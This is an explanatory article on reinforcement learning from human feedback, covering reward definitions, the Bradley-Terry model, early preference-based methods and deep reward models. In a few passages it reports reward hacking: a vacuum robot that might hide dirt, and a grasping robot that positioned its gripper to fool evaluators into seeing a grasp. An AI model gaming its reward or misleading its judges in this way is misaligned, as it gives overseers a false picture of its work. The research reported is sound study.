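# From direct policy optimisation to reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how feedback is actively collected

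## Learning from judgements instead of a written reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns how to behave from people's judgements of what it has done. Researchers developed the methods on simulated robots and video games, and the public learned of them through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022. The judgement is usually a comparison, in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead needs a numerical reward that somebody has defined in advance. The main argument for asking people is that such a reward is hard to define.

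### The basic terms, with a backflip

Suppose somebody wants Hopper, a simulated robot with one jointed leg, to do a backflip. At each instant the simulation has a *state*, which consists of the robot's height, the angles of its joints, and how fast everything is moving. The controller uses the state to choose an *action*, here a turning force at each of three joints. The simulator then calculates the next state, and the cycle repeats many times a second. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action from a state. In current work it is a neural network, and it usually gives a probability for each possible action. A complete run of states and actions is a *trajectory*. A short part of it, such as the second and a half in which Hopper jumps and lands, is a *segment*.

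A *reward* is a number attached to a single step, and the *return* is what the rewards add up to over a trajectory, often with later ones counting for less:

R(trajectory) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If three steps earn 0, 0 and 10 and γ is 0.9, the return is 8.1. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return. At first Hopper twitches more or less at random, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to higher returns more probable. The procedure is the same whether the rewards come from a programmer's formula or from a *reward model*, a function fitted to people's answers.

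The same vocabulary applies to language models. In Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the policy is the language model, the state is the prompt, and the action is the entire response, which receives a single reward. The response does not determine which prompt comes next, so the episode ends after one action and there is nothing to discount. A one-step problem like this is called a bandit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, uses the term for its own set-up, in which a customer's prompt comes in, the model responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. Conversations of several turns fit less neatly, though one can treat them as longer trajectories. The language model has also already learned a great deal from text before this training begins, whereas Hopper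 starts from nothing.

### Why the reward is hard to write

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) printed a hand-written reward for the backflip. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by 1 plus three small bonuses: 0.3 times the height, 0.1 times a term for pushing the joints the way they are already turning, and 0.05 times the backward drift. The reward took two hours to write and it worked, but the resulting flip looked much clumsier than one the same team trained from about 900 human comparisons. Anyone can recognise a good backflip, but a programmer can't derive weights like the 0.3 for height from knowing what one looks like.

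*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) identifies four problems with writing a reward by hand. The best known is reward hacking, where the system collects the reward without doing the job. The survey's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. The second problem is reward shaping. A robot moving at random would almost never earn a reward given only for a completed backflip, so the designer adds intermediate rewards, and it is easy to get the balance between these and the final reward wrong. The third is that some outcomes must be avoided above all else, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem. A reward of minus infinity breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose a finite penalty for death. Finally, most real tasks have several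 aims, and people who could choose sensibly between two outcomes may not know how much weight they give each aim.

Written rewards leave out some of what matters. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) gives the example of a driving reward that covers reaching the destination but omits safety margins, which every driver takes for granted.

One way around the problem is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person demonstrates the task and the learner infers the reward from the demonstration. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists its drawbacks: several different rewards can explain the same demonstration, good demonstrations have to exist, the learner struggles to do better than its teacher, and people do not always act the way they would like a machine to act. The need for good demonstrations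 probably rules out this method for Hopper, since few people could steer a one-legged body through a somersault.

Judging is much easier than demonstrating, but evaluators can be fooled. When OpenAI used human comparisons to train a robot to grasp objects, the robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the evaluators see depth. Reward hacking can therefore still occur with human feedback, through errors in the evaluator's judgement rather than flaws in a programmer's formula.

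### Why a person cannot score every step

Even if people can judge what they cannot specify, having a person give every reward would take too much time. The backflip policy used about 70 hours of simulated experience, which would take a person almost nine eight-hour days to watch at normal speed, and the backflip was an easy task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which reported the backflip, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) estimated that larger systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

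The 900 comparisons took less than an hour, or about four seconds each. A reward model fitted to those answers scored everything else. According to *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a person has to review around 0.1% of the behaviour under this scheme. The person no longer has to judge behaviour as fast as the machine produces it, and the question becomes how much the reward model can learn from each answer.

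Some tasks don't need a human judge. When a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now train language models on the outcome of the check, a method Lambert describes as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Human judgement is still used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness or the elegance of a backflip.

### From comparisons to numbers: the Bradley-Terry model

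A comparison contains no number. To get from "the left clip is better" to a reward, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every behaviour has a score R, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

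Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp R(A) gives the second, which is the logistic function of the gap. R(A) is the sum of the rewards over a segment for Hopper, and the single reward of a response for a language model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

Fitting a reward model means choosing its scores so that the answers people actually gave come out as probable as possible. In practice one minimises the negative log-likelihood, also known as the cross-entropy loss:

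Loss = −Σ log P(the preferred behaviour beats the other)

The sum runs over all the comparisons. Some values make it concrete:

| R(A) − R(B) | Chance of preferring A | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

With a gap of 2, an answer in favour of A adds little to the loss, because the model already predicted it, while an answer in favour of B adds a lot. How strongly a single answer pushes the gap up or down depends on the slope of the loss, which equals in size the probability that the model had given to the opposite answer. This is 0.12 for the expected answer and 0.88 for the surprising one. Some questions might therefore be worth more than others, because a predictable answer hardly changes the model.

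The procedure also converts how often people prefer one clip to another into a difference in predicted reward. If people compare the same two clips 100 times and choose A 73 times, the loss is lowest when A's predicted reward exceeds B's by log(73/27), or about 1.

Only gaps matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Add a constant c to both scores and it drops out:

(R(A) + c) − (R(B) + c) = R(A) − R(B)

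Scores of 3 and 1 give the first response a 0.88 probability of being preferred, and so do scores of 103 and 101, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two pairs. For language models, the added constant can even differ between prompts, provided that both responses answer the same prompt. With step-by-step rewards, adding a constant c to every step of a segment adds c times its length to the total, which cancels only when the two segments are equally long. Such a constant can also harm training when episodes vary in length, because a bonus on every step rewards the robot simply for keeping the episode going. Researchers usually fix the zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero, and the InstructGPT team set the average score of its human-written responses to zero.

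Doubling every reward also doubles the gaps between rewards, which changes the predicted preferences. A gap of 1 becomes 2, for example, and the predicted preference rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The scale of the rewards therefore reflects how consistently people choose. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes this explicit with a coefficient β that multiplies the reward. A person with a high β nearly always picks the better option, while a person with β = 0 chooses at random.

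The model describes real people reasonably well, with some known misfits. It implies that mistakes vanish as the gap grows, but real evaluators sometimes choose wrongly even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. People also disagree with one another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labellers who produced the training data agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same gap and each labeller answered independently, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.6.

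A deeper assumption is that one scale suits everybody. In simulated robot tasks, Lin and Brown trained a reward model on data from users who wanted different things, with one group supplying ten times as much data as the others. The model learned the users' shared preference for avoiding unsafe behaviour, but it also gave inflated scores to whatever the majority wanted.

People may not add up rewards when they watch a clip. Lin and Brown describe an alternative in which people judge how far each step falls short of the best available one. The two accounts can rate the same clip differently. A Hopper that crouches before its jump has earned nothing yet for rotation, so its sum of rewards is near zero, but a viewer who knows what the crouch is for might think it perfect.

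### Two names, and a shift without a clean break

The older name for much of this work is preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL). According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups introduced it independently in 2011, and "RLHF" came into use a decade later, at first for the same idea. The two terms have never been clearly distinguished, but many people associate PbRL with methods that adjust a policy directly from preferences, and RLHF with methods that fit a reward model first.

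The literature supports that division only in part. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Jeon and colleagues as confining PbRL to direct policy learning, but Jeon and colleagues say only that in PbRL the robot "might compute a policy directly", and they go on to discuss methods that recover a reward in the same passage. Wirth and colleagues define PbRL broadly, to include methods that learn a policy, a model that predicts which of two options the expert would prefer, or a utility function that scores each option by itself. Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model, and later authors cite their paper as a founding paper of RLHF, but Kaufmann and colleagues count it among those that place such work within PbRL.

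Recent papers have almost reversed the association. *PrefO2O* (2026), on robot learning, defines PbRL as learning a reward model from comparisons, and *RENEW* (2026) gives nearly the same definition for RLHF. Lin and Brown call PbRL with a reward model the "classical" method and treat learning a policy directly as the recent variant.

The most workable convention is the one Kaufmann and colleagues adopt, though they acknowledge that it is their own interpretation of inconsistent usage. RLHF is the broad class, in which human feedback of any kind defines the goal. PbRL is the part of RLHF that uses relative judgements, such as comparisons and rankings. Critiques of a single behaviour, corrections and natural-language comments belong to RLHF but not to PbRL. Both terms apply whether or not a method uses a reward model, and a separate term, *direct policy optimisation*, can cover every method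 that changes the policy from preferences without fitting one.

The often-mentioned shift from direct methods to reward models was a change in common practice, and it looks more modest than it is usually described. Kaufmann and colleagues write that reward modelling became dominant after the 2017 survey, and that direct optimisation was rarely used for a long time before language models revived it. They also describe the 2017 survey as mainly concerned with methods that derive no reward model. But of the fifteen entries in the survey's summary table, two learn a policy, two a preference model and eleven a utility function. Definitions may explain part of the discrepancy, since some of those utility functions score a whole trajectory, or the long-run prospects of a state, and do not give a reward for each step. Direct methods existed from the beginning, but fitting scores to preferences was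 also common well before 2017. Christiano and colleagues trace their basic approach to work from 2012 and 2014, which used hand-coded features on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. Their own robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and they replaced the hand-coded features with a neural network.

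## Improving a policy directly from preferences: the early methods

Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of PbRL by what each learns from comparisons. Some methods learn a policy by searching among candidates for one that tends to produce the behaviour people preferred. Others learn a preference model, which predicts the expert's choice between two actions in a given state. The rest learn a utility function, whose scores can rank behaviours nobody has compared. A reward model is a utility function that scores single steps.

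To teach Hopper a backflip, a policy learner would keep the controllers whose jumps people preferred in comparisons. A preference model might predict that people prefer tucking the leg in mid-air to stretching it, and a utility function would give each jump a numerical score.

Learning a preference model is close to learning a policy. If a model can predict the better of any two actions in a state, choosing the action that wins most of its pairings is already a policy. Wirth and colleagues classify preference-based policy iteration, the first method below, as learning a preference model. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024) groups it with DPO, the 2023 method for language models, as a way to learn a policy directly from preferences. Methods that learn a policy and methods that learn a preference model both belong to direct policy optimisation, since neither fits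 a reward.

### Trying each action and comparing the outcomes

Cheng and colleagues presented preference-based policy iteration in 2011, and a year later Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the full account. The method starts with a random policy and a sample of states, and repeats four steps:

1. In each state, try every available action once and let the current policy take over afterwards. A simulated run of this kind is a *roll-out*. Chance affects how a run turns out, so the algorithm makes several for each action.
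2. Compare the roll-outs of each pair of actions. If those that began with action a are better by a statistically significant margin than those that began with b, record that a beats b in this state. If there is no clear difference, record nothing.
3. Train a *label ranker* on these records. This is a model that takes a state and puts the available actions in order.
4. Make "take the top-ranked action" the new policy, and go back to step 1.

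Each round therefore tests whether changing a single action, then following the usual behaviour, would have turned out better. The ranker consists of one small classifier for every pair of actions, so three actions need 3 classifiers and seventeen need 136. Each classifier votes for one action in its pair, and the votes determine the ranking.

An older method, approximate policy iteration, uses the same roll-outs but learns from a state only when one action is clearly better than all the rest. That seldom happens when there are many similar actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the difference on two standard control problems. In the first, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the older method could learn from 59% of the states and the pairwise method from 74% when there were three possible pushes. With nine pushes, the shares were 27% and 78%. In the second, where an underpowered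 car has to rock its way out of a valley, the shares were 15% and 54% with nine actions. As the number of actions grew, the older method's best success rate fell, while the pairwise method's hardly changed. The study took its comparisons from ordinary numerical rewards rather than from people, so it tests the value of pairwise information, not of human feedback.

The second case study used a problem where a numerical reward is awkward. A simulated cancer patient has a tumour size and a level of toxicity from the drug, and each month for six months the policy chooses one of four doses. A larger dose shrinks the tumour but raises the toxicity. Earlier researchers had trained policies on this simulator with a written reward that needed four thresholds and eight scores, including the −60 for a patient's death. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced it with a rule for comparing two treatments. If only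 one patient survives, that patient's treatment wins. If both die, the treatments are incomparable. If both survive, a treatment wins only if it does at least as well on both the worst toxicity and the final tumour size. If each treatment does better on one of these measures, they are also incomparable.

No single score can represent a rule like this, because a score ranks or ties every pair, while the rule leaves some pairs incomparable. The method simply adds no training example for those pairs. Fürnkranz and colleagues trained on 1,000 simulated patients and tested on 200 new ones. The learned policy had a lower death rate than any of the four constant doses or a random choice of dose, and the differences were statistically significant. No random mixture of the constant doses could have improved on the policy's combination of tumour size and toxicity.

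A program judged the roll-outs in this experiment. The algorithm compared ten pairs of roll-outs for each of the six possible pairs of the four doses, so one state took 60 comparisons. A thousand states would take 60,000, which would occupy a person for about 67 hours at four seconds per comparison, the pace of the people who judged the backflip. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state as often as required.

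### A probability for every policy

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, set out in 2012 to learn from an expert with as few questions as possible. Each query shows two short runs from the same starting state, only ten time steps long in most of their tasks. They assume that the expert has some target policy in mind and picks the run that looks more like it. If the target policy is θ, the chance of preferring run A to run B is

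P(A preferred, given θ) = Φ((d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)) / σ)

Here d(A, θ) is the average distance between run A and the runs that θ would produce from the same start, where distance is the sum of the differences in states and actions at each step. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model, and σ is the amount of noise in the answers. Suppose σ is 1 and a policy's own runs lie at distance 1 from A and 2 from B. An expert with that policy in mind would choose A 84% of the time. For a second policy with the distances reversed, the figure would be 16%. An answer of "A" therefore multiplies the odds of the first policy against the second by about five.

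Bayes' rule combines the answers:

P(θ, given the answers) ∝ P(θ) × the product of P(each answer, given θ)

One answer shifts the probability of every policy, including those the expert has never watched. The distribution also shows where the learner is unsure, and Wilson and colleagues used this to choose questions in two ways. *Query by disagreement* draws a starting state and two policies from the current distribution, and sends the pair to the expert if the two would behave differently enough. *Expected belief change* generates a batch of candidate pairs. For each pair, it calculates how far each answer would move the distribution and averages the two movements, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then sends the pair with the largest average. This took about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

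In the car-in-a-valley task, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones. Choosing queries this way also helped a good deal in balancing a pole on a cart, but only slightly in the other two tasks. In Acrobot, where a two-link robot has to swing up into a handstand, random queries found the target policy after just 25 answers, so choosing queries could not save many. In the bicycle task, every run started close to balance, which made bad policies easy to spot, and good policies were not rare.

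The tenfold saving comes from a test that favoured the method. The expert was a program that answered by the same distance rule the learner assumed. The random baseline drew its policies from the initial distribution and ignored all earlier answers, so it kept showing behaviour that the learner already had reason to rule out. Some of the saving may therefore come from showing plausible policies rather than from picking the best pair among them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

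The distance is another weak point. Wirth and colleagues point out that a meaningful distance between two runs is hard to define in many tasks and takes a lot of domain knowledge. For example, two good backflips that start half a second apart would be far from each other when compared step by step, though a viewer would call them the same.

### Racing policies against each other

A method that compares policies directly does not need a distance between runs. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues took this approach in a 2013 workshop paper, *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, and added the theory in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2014). They treat a policy as a list of numbers and improve it by artificial evolution. In the 2014 experiments, each generation had seven candidates, and the best three shaped the next generation. This kind of evolution uses only the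 candidates' order, not their scores, and comparisons can supply that order.

The difficulty is that luck affects every run, and one comparison says little about which policy is better. The algorithm therefore holds a race. It runs all the candidates repeatedly and estimates, for each pair, how often a run of one beats a run of the other. After n runs of each policy, the estimate has a margin of error of

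√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Once the margin no longer includes one half, the algorithm knows which of the two is better. It stops running a candidate when no undecided pairing involving it could still matter, and spends the remaining runs on the close contests.

Policies that are nearly equal take many runs to rank. With δ at 0.05 and 100 runs of each policy, the margin is about 0.14, too wide to confirm that a policy with a true win rate of 60% is the better one. The number of runs required grows with the inverse square of the win rate's distance from one half, so a win rate of 55% takes four times as many runs as one of 60%. Even if each run were compared with only one opposing run, 100 runs of each policy would require 100 answers per pair of policies, and seven policies make 21 pairs. The answers can't be reused for the next generation because its policies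 are new.

The theory in the 2014 paper deals with a stranger problem. Policies can beat each other in a circle even when everybody agrees on the ranking of individual runs. Suppose three policies each produce one of three outcomes with equal chance, and a higher number is a better outcome:

| Policy | Possible outcomes | Beats | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B | 5 times in 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C | 5 times in 9 |
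| C | 3, 5, 7 | A | 5 times in 9 |

No policy here is best in terms of wins, and no set of scores for the three policies can match who beats whom. Busa-Fekete and colleagues settle such cases with Copeland's rule from voting theory, which ranks each candidate by how many rivals it beats. An incomparable pair of runs counts as half a win for each side. They prove that, given enough runs, the race is very likely to select from the top group, the smallest set of policies that each beat every policy outside it. If that group is no larger than the number of policies to be selected, the race finds all of it.

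They tested the method on the same cancer simulator. In the 2013 version, the death rates over six months were 20.9% for racing, 25.9% for preference-based policy iteration, 28.3% for the same evolutionary search with the written reward, and 33.7% for SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also used the written reward. Over twelve months, preference-based policy iteration had a slightly lower death rate than racing, 69.5% against 71.1%.

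The 2014 results were more mixed. SARSA learned fastest and matched the other methods on total reward, while the two preference-based methods kept more patients alive only during the first 4,000 or so training episodes. Busa-Fekete and colleagues then made the simulated disease less deadly, so that fewer comparisons ended with both patients dead and no preference between them. The preference-based methods then had the best survival, but scored no better than random or constant doses on the written reward. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suspect that the reward did not express the real aim. This is perhaps the best evidence from these early experiments that comparisons can capture something a formula misses, although the preferences were themselves generated by a simpler formula.

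### Scoring whole behaviours, and choosing what to show

*Preference-based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) considers a robot that learns without a simulator, so it has to learn from few runs and even fewer questions to the expert. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The algorithm fits an estimate of how good a policy is to these rankings and uses it to build the next candidate. The estimate is a utility function that scores a whole behaviour. The algorithm groups the robot's sensor readings into clusters, and the score depends on the share of time spent in each.

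From the start, the method favoured variety as well as a high estimated score when choosing which candidate to show the expert. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, the 2011 version added a bonus for differing from the most similar policy so far. The measure of difference is −1 if two policies visit exactly the same states, and 2 if they visit equally many states and share none. It takes no account of whether the differences matter to the expert.

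The group's 2012 paper replaced the bonus with the *expected utility of selection*. Let A be the best behaviour so far and B a candidate to show next to it. The value of showing B is

P(B wins) × E[U(B), given that B wins] + P(A wins) × E[U(A), given that A wins]

where U is the score and E an average over the scores that the answers so far leave possible. Suppose there are two equally likely accounts of what the expert wants, and A scores 5 under both. A safe candidate that scores 6 under both is sure to win, so the value of showing it is 6. A risky candidate scores 9 under one account and 1 under the other. Its average is only 5, but the value of showing it is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, because the expert will reject it if it is bad and A is still there to fall back on. The rule thus favours a gamble when the possible gain is large, and it has no interest in details of the expert's taste that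 would not change the best choice.

According to Akrour, under some models of how people answer, the pair with the highest value is also the pair that leaves the learner best off after the reply. Finding the latter pair directly would take much more computation. The group's 2014 paper kept the criterion and allowed for the expert making mistakes when two behaviours have similar scores. It also built the score from the individual steps of a run, so that ordinary reinforcement learning could optimise it. This score is close to a modern reward model, but uses a linear formula instead of a neural network. The group was choosing its questions carefully years before Christiano and colleagues fitted deep reward models.

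The group had to trade off the number of runs against the number of questions to the expert. In 2011 and 2012 they stopped the search for a good candidate early and asked the expert sooner. In 2014 they finished the search before each question, which saves questions but can waste many runs early on, when the learned score is still unreliable.

### Few answers on small tasks

Wirth and colleagues report that typical state-of-the-art methods needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy on the classic test problems, such as balancing a pole or driving the car out of the valley. Deep methods need 500 or more, which Akrour describes as orders of magnitude more than the older methods with active querying.

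The comparison makes the older methods look better than they were, because people had already solved part of the problem for them. Wilson and colleagues described the car by eight quantities computed from its position and speed, so a policy had 16 parameters. Their largest policy, for the bicycle, had 100. Wirth and colleagues put the practical limit of this kind of direct search at about a hundred parameters. A network that controls a robot from raw measurements has far more. Even a method with few features can need many preferences. One chess program in their survey scored positions with 15 hand-made features, but needed 2.12 million preferences to reach its best results. These came from annotations in published games, so nobody had to be asked. Nearly all of the small-task figures also come from simulated experts, which derived their answers from a known reward.

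The algorithms can hardly be compared. Wirth and colleagues found that even papers on the same test problem used different noise levels, features or limits on the actions, and that nobody had compared all the rules for choosing queries.

Some researchers still argue for skipping the reward model. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues argue that relying on a learned reward makes RLHF vulnerable to reward hacking, and that learning directly from noisy comparisons of trajectories is more robust. Without a reward model, the policy has no reward-model errors to exploit, but it can still produce behaviour that misleads the judge, as the grasping robot did.

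The effort of judging new behaviour was the main limit on the early direct methods. Policy iteration and racing need new roll-outs and new judgements for every improved policy. With Wilson and colleagues' distribution, each answer also informs the estimates of other policies, but only through a hand-chosen distance, and runs that the expert has not judged contribute nothing. Using a utility function avoids many of the new judgements but introduces its own errors.

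## Fitting a reward model and training against it

A learned utility becomes much more useful once an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train against it. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind for problems with continuous states and actions. It needs no simulator that can restart from any chosen state, and it repeats four steps:

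1. Fit a utility function to all the preferences collected so far.
2. Improve the policy against that function.
3. Run the new policy to get ten new trajectories.
4. Take the new trajectory with the highest predicted utility and ask the expert whether it beats the best one so far.

The utility of a state is a weighted sum of features, and fitting means finding the weights. Suppose that Hopper's jumps have two features, height and rotation, with weights a and b. The expert prefers a jump with height 3 and rotation 1 to a jump with height 1 and rotation 2. Every pair of weights for which

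3a + b > a + 2b, or 2a > b

agrees with this answer, so the answer alone can't settle the weights. Wirth and colleagues look for the weights that put the widest gaps between preferred and rejected trajectories. In the simpler of their two versions, each weight has to lie between −1 and 1, and a gap in the wrong direction counts double. After this one answer, the rule gives height a weight of 1 and rotation a weight of −1. Hopper would learn to jump high and avoid turning, and later answers would have to correct that.

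The second step limits how far the policy can move in one round by capping the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This keeps the policy somewhat random, so it continues to produce varied trajectories that are informative to compare. Each round also rescores every recorded state transition with the latest utility, so old experience remains usable when the estimate of what the expert wants changes.

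In Acrobot, the method reached a median score of −211 after fifteen rounds with about one preference each, compared with −385 for an earlier preference-based method. The preferences came from a known reward, not from people. The method did well with random exploration, and Wirth and colleagues suggested that elaborate exploration schemes might be unnecessary. But its utility functions were weighted sums of 25 to 700 features, which are a poor way to describe a video game from its pixels.

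### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and ran three processes side by side:

- The policy acts in the simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
- A program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person.
- The reward model trains on the growing database of answers.

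The processes run asynchronously, so the policy trains against a reward that keeps changing. The team chose policy-gradient algorithms because they had worked with changing rewards before.

Each clip lasts between 1 and 2 seconds. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards "can't tell" answers. The reward model gives a number to each step, and the totals for the two clips go into the Bradley-Terry formula. The person doesn't mark which moment made a clip better, so an answer in favour of clip A pushes up the reward of every step in A and pushes down the reward of every step in clip B by the same amount. Over many answers, the kinds of step that appear repeatedly in winning clips end up with high rewards.

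Because the model treats one answer in ten as random, a single mistaken click adds at most −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the answers, and the policy receives the average of their normalised outputs. The program also uses the ensemble to choose queries. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each network predict the winner, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks predict that A wins with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair probably goes to the person. If all three predict 0.5, the variance is zero and the pair is not sent, even though the outcome is uncertain.

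Labelling is fastest at the start of training. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the labels compare clips from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then falls to half its initial value after two million frames and a third after four million. On Atari, the reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, to keep up with the policy's current behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues also removed clues to the goal from the tasks. The standard robotics tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, which is itself a sign that falling is bad, so they replaced these early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from comparisons. Atari games show the score on the screen, so they blacked it out.

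### What people's answers achieved

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward, though progress was less steady. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to any behaviour that usually leads to success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot. There they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

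Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. Agents trained on simulated labels matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, and did so more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert. In SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but never caught up. Human labels mostly worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. With human labels, the agent could not get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels did better than the standard algorithm trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

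Besides Hopper's backflip, the team taught two more behaviours outside the benchmarks. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the other cars, though changes in the background confused it.

The benchmark results are weaker evidence than they look. Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, and one author did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks. The contractors' instructions also nearly spelled out the reward. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by its height. These experiments show that people can communicate a known goal through comparisons. The backflip is better evidence for the method's intended use, although the authors gave that feedback themselves and judged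 the result by eye.

People saw less than 1% of what the agents did. On Atari, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, against about $25 for computing, so Christiano and colleagues saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels much further. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, which had asked about whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time.

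### Removing one part at a time

The team removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. These ablations used 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

| Change | Finding |
|---|---|
| Choose queries at random | Better than choosing by disagreement on some tasks |
| Train one reward network and choose queries at random | No separate conclusion |
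| Gather all labels at the start | Poor results, sometimes with bizarre behaviour |
| Drop one form of regularisation (a penalty on large network weights) | No separate conclusion |
| Compare single frames (robotics only) | Far more comparisons needed for the same result |
| Fit the true total reward of each clip | Much worse than comparisons on robotics, mixed on Atari |

The most revealing failure came from gathering all the labels at the start. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the early clips never showed, and the reward model has to extrapolate. In Pong, the model sometimes learned to penalise losing a point but not to reward scoring one. The agent then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. People therefore have to keep judging clips while the policy learns, at least when its behaviour changes this much.

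Christiano and colleagues report that choosing queries by the variance rule worked worse than choosing them at random on some tasks. They call the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose each query by how much its answer was expected to help, but they left that for later work. Three networks trained on a few hundred answers may also be too few to measure disagreement reliably.

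The last two rows of the table show why people were asked to compare short clips. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. With longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to length. The model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The team therefore chose the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening. Comparisons worked better than exact scores on the robotics tasks, even though the scores came from the true reward without any error. This is probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which makes them hard for a network to predict, while a comparison needs only their order.

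### Where the saving comes from

Training a reward model on an answer about one clip also changes its predicted rewards for similar clips, including clips from policies that do not exist yet. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected at most 60,000 human labels for a task. Their reward model scored two million outputs during training, more than thirty for each label.

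Researchers can also test a reward model before training a policy against it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this with a model that scored summaries of Reddit posts. They asked people to improve summaries with very small edits, then checked whether the model preferred the edited versions. It did so 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person had done something, the model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. The tests also revealed a bias towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

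Finally, labelling and training can run at different speeds. Ziegler and colleagues at first ran them together, pausing training whenever labels fell behind schedule and always keeping at least 1,000 queries waiting at the labelling company. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and careless labellers' answers had often reached the reward model before anyone noticed. They recommended working in batches instead, in which people label a large set of outputs, the reward model trains on those labels, and the policy trains against the fixed reward model before the next batch. Stiennon and colleagues used batches.

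How often new labels are needed depends on the task. In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labels collected before training worked as well as labels collected throughout it for making a story's continuation more cheerful or more descriptive. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with continuously collected labels 64% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 71%). Each method had only one training run, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

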